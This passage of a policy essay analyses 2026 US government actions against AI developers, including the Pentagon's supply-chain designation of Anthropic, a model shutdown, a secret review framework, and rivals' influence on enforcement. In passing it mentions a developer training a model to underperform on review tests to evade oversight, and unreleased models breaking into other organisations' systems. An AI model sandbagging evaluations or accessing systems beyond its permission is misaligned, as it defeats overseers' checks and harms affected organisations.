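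The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She read the 2018 law as a defence against "nefarious actors" who use deception, and warned that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon thought unreasonable. According to CCIA, her dissent dealt only with the statute, so it gives little support to the claim of retaliation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary although Congress had described the threats it meant.

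The majority's practical point has some force. An army needs to know that its software will work, and a supplier with sincere scruples can stop it from working just as a spy can. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government, makes this argument. But the argument is weaker than it seems as a case against Anthropic in particular, because other developers' models also refuse requests and behave unpredictably, and the government had conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that when judges raised this unpredictability in May, the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and the prospect of "new red lines". Trust is a legitimate concern for a buyer,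 but it is also the reason that is hardest to distinguish from resentment.

The courts were also judging different official conduct. Lin considered the president's post, Hegseth's ban on outside business and the designation together, so the insults and the excessive scope counted as evidence about all three. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing one procurement decision under one law. An exclusion from the Pentagon's own systems looks much more like a customer's choice than a general boycott does.

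The D.C. Circuit and Judge Lin also described the speech differently. The D.C. Circuit said that the Pentagon hadn't acted because of Anthropic's "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". Lin had found retaliation for criticising the Pentagon's position on military AI. An official could easily be indifferent to a company's views on regulation and still be furious that it had embarrassed him in the newspapers.

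Deference to officials widened the gap. Judges know little about military systems, so they have good reason to respect officials' predictions about them. The D.C. Circuit said that such assessments call for "more deference". Lin accepted the principle but thought there was no prediction here to respect, since nobody had given a reason to expect sabotage. But judges often detect a false reason by noticing that it is implausible, so the more readily they accept an official's estimate of the risk, the less they can learn from it about his honesty.

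The two courts also disagreed about when Anthropic was entitled to a hearing. Lin held that it should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. She cited a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier about a firm the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company". In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit accepted a hearing afterwards. The 2018 law allows this when national security is urgent, but the urgency is hard to believe because the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

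Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. If they do, Anthropic is free of the boycott and the government-wide ban, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction, and both sides had asked the court hearing that appeal to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

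### Suspicion in cases that may have merit

In October 2016 AT&T, which owned the satellite service DirecTV, agreed to buy Time Warner, the owner of CNN, for about $85 billion. Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, detested CNN and promised the same day to block the deal. The Justice Department sued to stop it in November 2017. The department's antitrust chief, Makan Delrahim, had said the year before that he saw no major antitrust problem with the deal.

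The department had a reasonable theory that AT&T could raise rival distributors' prices by threatening to withhold popular channels from them. Officials had worried about similar harms when Comcast bought NBCUniversal in 2011, but had allowed that deal with conditions. AT&T cited it as a similar case that had been treated differently, and asked for records of contacts between the White House and the department. Judge Richard Leon refused the request in February 2018. He applied the demanding approach of *Armstrong* and found that AT&T hadn't shown that officials had singled it out.

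The trial was therefore about television prices. Leon ruled for AT&T in June 2018 because he found the department's evidence of harm weak, and an appeals court agreed in February 2019. The following month, Jane Mayer reported in *The New Yorker* that Trump had told an aide in 2017 to get the suit filed. Delrahim had denied taking instructions from the White House, and Mayer's article doesn't show that the order reached him. If it did, the evidence AT&T had wanted became public only after the case ended.

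AT&T had to wait about 20 months to complete its purchase, and suspicion of Trump's motive did not help it in court. Nor did the motive make the department's theory wrong. In November 2018, when AT&T owned HBO, a dispute over fees took the channel off Dish, a rival satellite service, and the department said this was the sort of harm it had predicted. An advocate of tougher merger control could reasonably have supported the suit but objected to the president's remarks, which let AT&T present an ordinary antitrust argument as a vendetta.

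Suspicion did more damage to the Pentagon's JEDI project, a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Many people expected Amazon to win it. Trump had often attacked Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who owned the *Washington Post*. In July 2019, Trump said he was looking into the contract. The Pentagon awarded it to Microsoft that October, and Amazon sued, blaming Trump's hostility.

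In February 2020 a judge stopped work on the contract, on the narrower ground that the Pentagon had probably misjudged part of Microsoft's proposal for storing data. The Pentagon's inspector general found that senior officials hadn't pressured the staff who chose Microsoft. But he couldn't establish the White House's full role, because it had limited what witnesses could say about its communications. The Pentagon reconsidered and chose Microsoft again. In April 2021 the judge refused to dismiss Amazon's claim of bias, and in July the Pentagon cancelled the contract, saying its needs had changed. In 2022 it divided a replacement contract among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

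No court decided whether Amazon lost the contract because of Trump's hostility. The staff may well have chosen the better bid, but the military still lost almost two years. Safety advocates have reason to fear the same thing in AI enforcement. If an official insults a dangerous developer before restricting it, the developer gains a serious legal argument, and a judge may suspend a justified restriction.

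### The limits of a lawsuit

Lin's first order came 27 days after the posts by Trump and Hegseth, and the export controls on Fable did not last that long. A judge can act within days in an emergency, but the company needs strong evidence immediately. The D.C. Circuit's refusal in April also shows that national security can make judges hesitate. A lawsuit is more useful against a lasting ban, or a contract officials intend to award to somebody else, than against a short shutdown.

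A lawsuit also works better against indiscreet officials. Calvert (2026), in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, points out that the Pentagon could have just ended Anthropic's contract. A more careful secretary would write down the reasons first, wait a few weeks before acting and post nothing online. He could also use the Pentagon's own statute to limit disclosure of a designation. On its face, the statute then bars any federal court from reviewing it. An article in Lawfare argues that a company would have several ways around that bar, but the company would have to win the right to be heard in court before it could argue about motive.

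The June order resembles this quieter kind of action. It followed a report of a jailbreak, and officials soon restricted OpenAI's newest model too, so a judge might have found that the government would have treated a friendlier company the same way. Anthropic's doubts about the order's legal basis would probably have given it a stronger case than a claim of retaliation.

Courts help least with favouritism. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked judges to make the Food and Drug Administration act against the unapproved use of drugs in executions. The Supreme Court held that courts normally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. If officials restrict one company's dangerous model but leave a favoured company's equally dangerous model on sale, the restricted company may persuade a judge to lift its own restriction. But neither that company nor a safety advocate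 can usually get a judge to restrict the favoured company's model too.

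## How a power used on one company spreads to others

The Pentagon dispute set a legal precedent, a ruling that other judges have to follow. A company excluded under the 2018 supply-chain statute can challenge the exclusion only in the D.C. Circuit, so that court's broad reading of "manipulate" applies to every federal supplier unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. The June order against Anthropic set no precedent because no court ruled on it.

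A political precedent changes what officials dare to do and what companies expect of them, even though it binds nobody. Suppose officials ask a developer to hold back a model for two weeks, which would cost it 10 units of profit, while a forced shutdown would cost it 100. The developer does better to agree if it thinks refusing carries more than a 10% chance of a shutdown. Most developers could reasonably have put that chance near zero until June, when a US administration first made a company withdraw a model. Officials can therefore change how all the other developers behave by shutting down one, without threatening the rest.

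### From Kaspersky to Anthropic

Supply-chain powers took years to spread. In 2011 Congress gave the Pentagon a temporary power to exclude suppliers, because officials feared that hostile governments would plant flaws in equipment the military bought. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned against buying from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, and three months later Congress banned it throughout the government. In August 2018 Congress barred agencies from buying Huawei's and ZTE's equipment and, in the same law, made the Pentagon's power permanent.

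The bans on Kaspersky and Huawei named their targets, so officials couldn't use them against anyone else. In December 2018 Congress passed a government-wide statute with such companies in mind, but the statute let agency heads exclude any supplier that met a general description. In 2025 intelligence officials used another part of the same act for the first time, against Acronis, a Swiss software company. In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic.

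Congress had good reasons for the general wording. Critics of selective enforcement usually prefer general rules to bans on named companies, and a statute that could not apply to American suppliers would be useless if one were compromised. But officials can use a general rule against companies Congress never considered, so the rule's limits matter more than its first target. Anthropic won under the statute that required "an adversary" and lost under the one that covered "any person", although the two courts disagreed about more than wording.

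### OpenAI's turn

The June order spread much faster. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that less than two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. US officials had never before asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July.

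Officials might have restricted GPT-5.6 even without the order against Anthropic. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that OpenAI had been working with them on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. On this account, officials treated the two companies alike because they had built similar models.

The June order probably did make a difference, though more to how severe the restriction on GPT-5.6 was than to whether there was one. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but hadn't expected the government to approve each customer. Two days before the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also discussed the model with Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had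 tested and approved it. The president had given Lutnick's department only a consulting role in reviewing new models, so the letter Lutnick had just sent Anthropic better explains his influence over GPT-5.6.

### The "voluntary" framework

Trump had set out a procedure for new models in an executive order on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Agencies were to design a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The NSA director would decide whether a model was capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". Its developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and officials would choose together. Trump had rejected an earlier draft with a 90-day review because he thought it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan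 Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days run before a model's release to trusted partners, not its public release. Trump didn't define "trusted partner" or limit how long a model could stay with such partners, so the public might wait much longer than a month.

After the Anthropic shutdown, critics quoted section 3(c) of the order, under which nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. Trump denied only that his new framework created a licensing power. He didn't forbid agencies to use powers they already had under other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves those. Lutnick could therefore impose an export licence requirement on Anthropic ten days after the order without breaching its text. Anthropic couldn't have sued to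 enforce the disclaimer either, because section 5 also rules out any right that a company could enforce against the government.

Officials finished the framework in early August and discussed it with executives from leading companies on 4 August. People briefed on those meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that neither term is clearly defined. Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to work with the administration, while Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, might not. Differences in capability could justify treating the companies differently, but if outsiders can't check the threshold, they can't rule out that officials set it to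 spare particular companies.

The White House refused to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). In November officials declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

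Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them and escape review. But that risk doesn't justify hiding the deadlines, the name of the official who decides or how to appeal. A Semafor columnist suggested in August that officials had little to hide because they were still working out the process, but this explanation was harder to believe by November.

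When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball argued that it would work as involuntary preapproval. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he took the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof, and added that nobody, apparently not even the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. People who disagree about most AI policy have reached the same conclusion. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the case at length, and the free-market writer Adam Thierer called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

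Licensing is de facto if companies wait for official approval that no law requires. The release of GPT-5.6 fits this definition. OpenAI had planned an open launch, held it back at the government's request and went ahead the day after Axios reported a green light, though a White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases. Ramkumar reports that executives have said it would be risky to skip the review, especially if somebody later found a safety problem. That risk is only partly political, because a developer that skipped even a fair review would look terrible after an accident. The best evidence that the review is voluntary would be a developer that declined it, released a powerful model anyway and suffered no reprisal.

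### From dangerous capabilities to unwelcome answers

Officials can also use an existing power for a new purpose. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about chatbot answers he disliked. A conservative website had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, and some had put Donald Trump last. Bailey suggested that this might be deceptive under the state's consumer-protection law. He demanded internal records on how the companies shaped their chatbots' responses, including from Microsoft, whose chatbot had declined to give a ranking.

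An attorney general could use the same law against a developer that lied about its safety tests, because "deceptive" is vague enough to invoke against both that lie and a ranking of presidents. Such a ranking is an opinion, and Bailey would probably have lost if he had tried to punish one in court. But he could demand the records without first winning a case.

Two weeks after Bailey's letters, Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to accuracy. The order covers only what the government buys, and Trump wrote in it that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace".

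Both of these came nearly a year before the shutdown of Fable, so the shutdown didn't cause them. They show that some officials already wanted to influence chatbots' answers and used the fairly weak tools they had. Control over release dates is a stronger tool. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that if the government can hold up a developer's revenue, officials can extract concessions that may start out harmless and later restrict speech. The Center for American Progress says it is easy to imagine officials secretly demanding changes to a model's answers as a condition of release.

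Neither organisation cites a case where this has happened, and the executive order's test concerns cyber capabilities, not opinions. The worry is that it could happen undetected. If officials demanded a change publicly, a company or its users could challenge it under the First Amendment. But in a private negotiation over a launch, the company might quietly make the change because a lawsuit would take longer than the delay it was trying to avoid.

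The evidence is better for another change of purpose, from deciding whether a model is safe to deciding who gets it first. CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) found that officials had begun choosing which companies could use new models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. Vetting has an obvious security purpose, given officials' suspicions about one of Anthropic's partners in South Korea. But early access is also valuable. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leave out the Democratic National Committee.

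### Why the other companies stay quiet

Companies could resist this together, since each might be next. The political scientist Barry Weingast explains why they often don't in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). In his model, a ruler can abuse one of two groups of citizens and stay in power as long as the other group doesn't help the victims resist.

The same reasoning applies to two developers, A and B. Suppose each is worth 8 units, and officials take an unjustified action against A that would cost A 3 units. Resisting costs a company 1 unit, and officials back down only if both companies resist. These numbers are invented. Each cell lists A's result first.

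| | B stays quiet | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays quiet** | 5, 8 | 5, 7 |
| **A resists** | 4, 8 | 7, 7 |

B does better by staying quiet, whatever A does. A can foresee this, and resisting alone would give it a payoff of 4 instead of 5, so it stays quiet too. Officials can then use the same power against B, and A has no reason to help.

B may decide differently if it looks ahead. Suppose officials who fail once won't try again, but officials who succeed will act once more, with a probability *p* of choosing B. B then expects to lose 3*p* later if it stays quiet now, and loses 1 today if it resists, so it should resist if *p* is above one third and it trusts A to resist too. But B may also win customers when officials shut A down. If those customers are worth 2 units, B gives up 3 in total by resisting, and would only break even if it were certain to be next.

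In Weingast's account, citizens escape this trap if they agree beforehand on what counts as an abuse and expect each other to act on it. A constitution can supply that agreement. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) develops the idea that law depends on such coordination among ordinary people as well as on the state. The secret framework makes this coordination harder. If officials act against A under an unpublished standard, B can't easily tell whether they abused their power or A broke a sensible rule.

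Some people who were not the target did resist. Thierer admitted he was tempted to tell Anthropic "Play stupid games, win stupid prizes", but he still objected. Zvi praised him and complained about the many people who cheered. OpenAI complied with the government's process and criticised it in public only after officials had applied it to OpenAI. Competitors did more for Anthropic in court during the Pentagon dispute.

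The model assumes that the official action is an abuse. But if A's AI system really is dangerous, an industry that unites against every intervention will keep that system on the market, and a safety advocate should prefer B to stay quiet. Advocates want companies to resist arbitrary actions and accept justified ones, so they have their own reason to want published criteria, apart from fairness to the companies.

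### The argument that government can act

The spread of a power is good news for someone who thinks it is necessary. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, written the weekend after the shutdown, Zvi called the order a terrible precedent but saw a silver lining that "might be large". Like Yudkowsky, he thought the order undermined the claim that officials would never dare to act, since they had just acted despite great economic and political downsides. He also concluded that advocates should work out now how to pause or withdraw a model properly, because officials in a crisis might otherwise do it badly again.

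Zvi thought the company's response set a precedent too. He considered the government's request foolish, but he wrote that Anthropic should have taken Fable down when officials insisted. That would have established that a developer withdraws a model on request while the two sides sort out the facts. This is a good point, because officials will probably be right in some future dispute, and a habit of withdrawing the model first would be valuable then. Officials with a grudge could also exploit this habit, unless they had to justify the request within a few days.

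His argument about the government is sound but limited. Officials took a leading model offline in a day, so a shutdown is possible. But it lasted less than three weeks and targeted a company many of them distrusted. Their framework then exempted open models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. Stopping a company with friends in the White House, or every company for a year, would be far harder, and the June order is weak evidence that any administration would try. Some of the capacity to act also predates the shutdown. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that Trump's executive order rejects licensing but sets up the benchmark that a mandatory system would need.

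If the shutdown had convinced legislators that something could be done, they should have started creating a proper power. Six days after the shutdown, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described Congress as "frozen" on AI before the midterm elections, despite a bipartisan safety bill in the House. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised the question of whether safety and security concerns warranted replacing the voluntary approach with federal testing requirements.

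In August, five Democratic senators complained about the administration's handling of new models. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they argued that rigorous and predictable review needed a statute. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked the Treasury Secretary about oversight of unreleased models. Members of Congress also introduced two bills, the AI Kill Switch Act and the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian agency. Neither had become law by the end of the month.

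The shutdown was only partly responsible for this. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), from the senator's office, attributes his letter to incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models got into other organisations' systems, which would have alarmed him even without the shutdown. The Democrats, however, were reacting to what they considered the government's haphazard treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI. They took the June order mainly as a lesson in how not to intervene, which supports Zvi's advice to prepare better methods more than his hope that a bad action would set a useful example.

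The general supply-chain statute came fifteen months after the order to remove Kaspersky's software. The same interval would put an AI law in September 2027, so it is still early to judge Congress by its speed. The law's contents matter more than its timing. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model quickly, but wants the restriction to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

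## How rival companies influence enforcement

A company can give officials complaints and evidence against a competitor, or lobby for rules that cost its competitors more than they cost it. It can also wait until officials act and then take the business the target loses.

Safety advocates shouldn't reject an enforcement action just because a rival company wanted it. Competitors understand the technology, and they are often the first to notice misconduct or suffer from it. But they choose which evidence to bring, and they have little reason to report faults they share.

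### Why a company might want a rule

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which is called regulatory capture. A rule that keeps out newcomers may be worth millions to each of a few companies while costing each customer a few cents, so the companies lobby and the customers don't bother. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new major airline start since 1938.

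Stigler mostly treated an industry as one interest group. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explain in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why one company might want a rule that hurts its rivals. A company can gain even from a rule that raises its own costs, if the rule raises prices by more than it raises the company's cost per unit.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a large AI developer sells 100 units and a small one sells 10. Each unit sells for 10 and costs 8 to make. A new rule makes every developer pay 30 for safety tests, whatever its size. The small developer leaves the market, and the large one takes over its customers and raises its price to 10.5.

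| | Large developer's profit | Small developer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 200 | 20 |
| Tests for every developer | 245 | 0 |
| Tests only for large developers | 170 | 20 |

The large developer gains 45 from a rule that makes it pay for tests. It would lose 10 if it couldn't raise its price, but it breaks even with a price rise of about 1%. Exempting small developers removes the advantage.

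A company that lobbies for such a rule is more likely to succeed if it has allies who support the rule for moral reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle called this pairing *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), after American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on religious grounds, and bootleggers profited because legal shops were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for what the bootleggers wanted.

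Campaigners with self-interested allies, like the Baptists in Yandle's story, can be right about their cause but risk letting those allies shape the details of the law. In 1977 American environmentalists and producers of dirty eastern coal both backed a change to the Clean Air Act that in effect made new power stations install expensive scrubbers even if they burned cleaner western coal. The change protected the eastern producers' market and made cleaning the air more expensive than it needed to be.

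### When the complaining rivals were right

Microsoft's competitors worked hard to get the government to sue it. In 1996 lawyers for Netscape, whose web browser Microsoft was trying to displace, sent the Justice Department a paper of more than 200 pages setting out a case against Microsoft. Sun Microsystems and Oracle also pressed for action. The Senate Judiciary Committee held hearings on Microsoft under its chairman, Orrin Hatch, whose home state of Utah was the base of another rival, Novell. Oracle later hired private detectives, who tried to buy the rubbish of a trade group that supported Microsoft.

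The Justice Department and 20 states sued Microsoft in May 1998, and Netscape's chief executive was the first witness. But the government relied heavily on Microsoft's own emails and contracts, which a rival could not have slanted. They showed, for instance, that Microsoft had restricted how computer makers could promote Netscape's browser on Windows computers.

In June 2001, all seven judges who heard Microsoft's appeal agreed that it had illegally protected its monopoly. They rejected or sent back other parts of the case and cancelled an order to break up the company. They also removed the trial judge because he had secretly criticized Microsoft to reporters while the case was pending, but they let his factual findings stand because Microsoft hadn't shown that they were biased. Microsoft's rivals got a ruling that it had broken the law, but not the break-up that would have weakened it most.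 The ruling came too late for Netscape, which AOL had bought two years earlier.

Microsoft could fairly complain that its rivals had started the case against it. The complaint didn't help it much, because independent judges checked the evidence and didn't have to rely on the rivals' word. When officials act within a day on a confidential report, no one independent checks the evidence first.

### The fight over OpenAI's structure

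OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and later put its business into a subsidiary that the non-profit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended this control. Because OpenAI was a charity incorporated in Delaware and based in California, the attorneys general of both states could object.

Meta, which competes with OpenAI, wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that month, urging him to stop the conversion. It warned that start-ups would copy OpenAI by raising money as charities and turning into businesses once they had something to sell. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and has run his own AI company, xAI, since 2023, had already sued. In February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the assets the non-profit controlled, and OpenAI's board refused.

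Safety groups wanted intervention too. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, filed a brief supporting Musk's request for an order to halt the conversion. Former OpenAI employees and other critics formed a coalition called Not For Private Gain. A separate group of non-profits and labour leaders petitioned Bonta in April 2025. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable purpose.

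Sharing a cause with Musk exposed advocates to legal demands from OpenAI. The company subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticized it, asking about their links to him, among other things. Encode said that it took no money from Musk and that OpenAI was trying to intimidate its critics, while OpenAI said it had good reason to ask who was behind the opposition. A small charity has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena even if it has nothing to hide.

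In May 2025 OpenAI changed its plan so that the non-profit would stay in control, and it completed the restructuring that October after both attorneys general agreed not to object. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained terms under which the non-profit alone appoints and removes the business's directors, the business must put public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests, and the non-profit keeps its access to OpenAI's research. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that within a year at least two of the non-profit's directors, including the chair of its safety committee, must not sit on the business's board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that this committee can block product releases.

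California secured its conditions in a signed agreement, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). OpenAI also promised to stay in the state. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake then worth $130 billion, about 26% of the business, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

The critics were partly satisfied. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions and called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. A committee can stop a release, but that power matters little unless the committee is willing to use it. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the non-profit's control "is illusory", because no one had seen it impose its values on the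 business.

These conditions did little for Meta or xAI. Meta had wanted the conversion stopped, which would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money, and a safety committee doesn't help Meta commercially. This suggests that the attorneys general used rivals' complaints without adopting their aims. The attorneys general also had a reason to pick OpenAI that was unrelated to its rivals, since neither Anthropic nor xAI had ever been a charity.

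Musk took his suit to trial in spring 2026, claiming that OpenAI's leaders had turned a charity into a moneymaking company behind his back after he had given it $38 million. Nine jurors deliberated for two hours and decided that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. She said so much evidence supported the verdict that she had been prepared to dismiss the claims "on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

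OpenAI told the court that Musk was trying to slow down a competitor, which he denied. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* points out that the jury didn't decide whether this was true or whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Advocates who relied on Musk's case got no ruling on the mission, which was the question they cared about, while those who went to the attorneys general got enforceable conditions from officials who had no stake in a rival.

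### Amazon's warning

Amazon had reasons both to oppose and to favor the June order against Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. It also sells Claude to its cloud customers. But it makes competing models, called Nova, and may have wanted a reputation in Washington for reporting security problems.

Amazon probably lost more than it gained from the shutdown, because its stake in Anthropic was worth much more than any business Nova could have picked up in three weeks. Amazon's staff also lost access to the model, and one engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked about their company having "snitched". These losses are a reason to doubt that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was trying to hurt a competitor.

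Jassy may not have been volunteering a complaint. Politico quoted an unnamed source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon's only public statement, that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks", is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it. But Jassy knew about Anthropic's quarrel with the administration, so he could have guessed that officials would react less calmly to a warning about its model than to one about another company's.

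Amazon's Jassy had warned officials about every frontier developer's models, but the officials acted only against Anthropic, so the choice of a single target seems to have been their own. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't reach the bar Mythos had set. If that is right, it is a real reason for treating the companies differently.

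The role of the other companies that called senior officials is more worrying than Amazon's, because nobody has named them. They could have been banks worried about hackers, or developers that stood to win Fable's customers. In an antitrust case, both the judge and the defendant would know which. Anthropic had only an afternoon to argue its case, and it couldn't answer callers it didn't know about.

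### Taking the contract and backing the loser

NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that OpenAI agreed a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion in February. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful" wording that Anthropic had refused. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the agreement still ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. After an outcry, OpenAI tightened the terms on surveillance, and Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

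OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon is weaker evidence of retaliation against Anthropic than its timing suggests. If OpenAI got the same limits Anthropic had asked for, the Pentagon can't have excluded Anthropic over those limits, but the two companies' terms may have differed. Anthropic wanted its own prohibitions in the contract, whereas OpenAI relied more on existing law and on its control over how it supplied the models. The Pentagon could accept one approach and refuse the other without holding a grudge.

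Anthropic's two-year agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, only about 0.2% of the $47 billion in annual revenue the company was on course for by May. A rival could have gained far more from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's attempt to stop every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic. The punishment backfired among ordinary users, and the next day Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps, ahead of ChatGPT.

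OpenAI also said publicly that the Pentagon shouldn't have labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Altman asked officials to offer every developer the terms OpenAI had accepted. Nearly 40 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. Microsoft filed one too, asking the court to pause the designation.

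Microsoft had commercial reasons to support Anthropic. It had put Claude into products it sold to the government and had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. It was also one of OpenAI's largest owners, so its interests were as mixed as Amazon's. The employees had less to gain and risked annoying their employers' largest potential customer, so their support is better evidence than Microsoft's that people in the industry thought the Pentagon was wrong.

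Companies were quieter in June. At the G7 summit in France, five days after Fable went offline, Altman sat beside President Trump while Amodei sat across the table. Herrera and Nolan report that Altman had said nothing publicly about the new order by then. One difference is that the Pentagon threatened every contractor that wanted to set terms, while the June order kept a popular competitor off the market just before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. OpenAI may also have thought the officials' safety concerns had some merit.

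### The charge that Anthropic seeks capture

Anthropic's critics say it, too, uses government against rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments (The Star, *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*).

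Sacks is describing the second row of the table above, in which tests for everyone drive out the small developer. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) replied that Anthropic had supported something closer to the third row. California's 2025 disclosure law, SB 53, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers.

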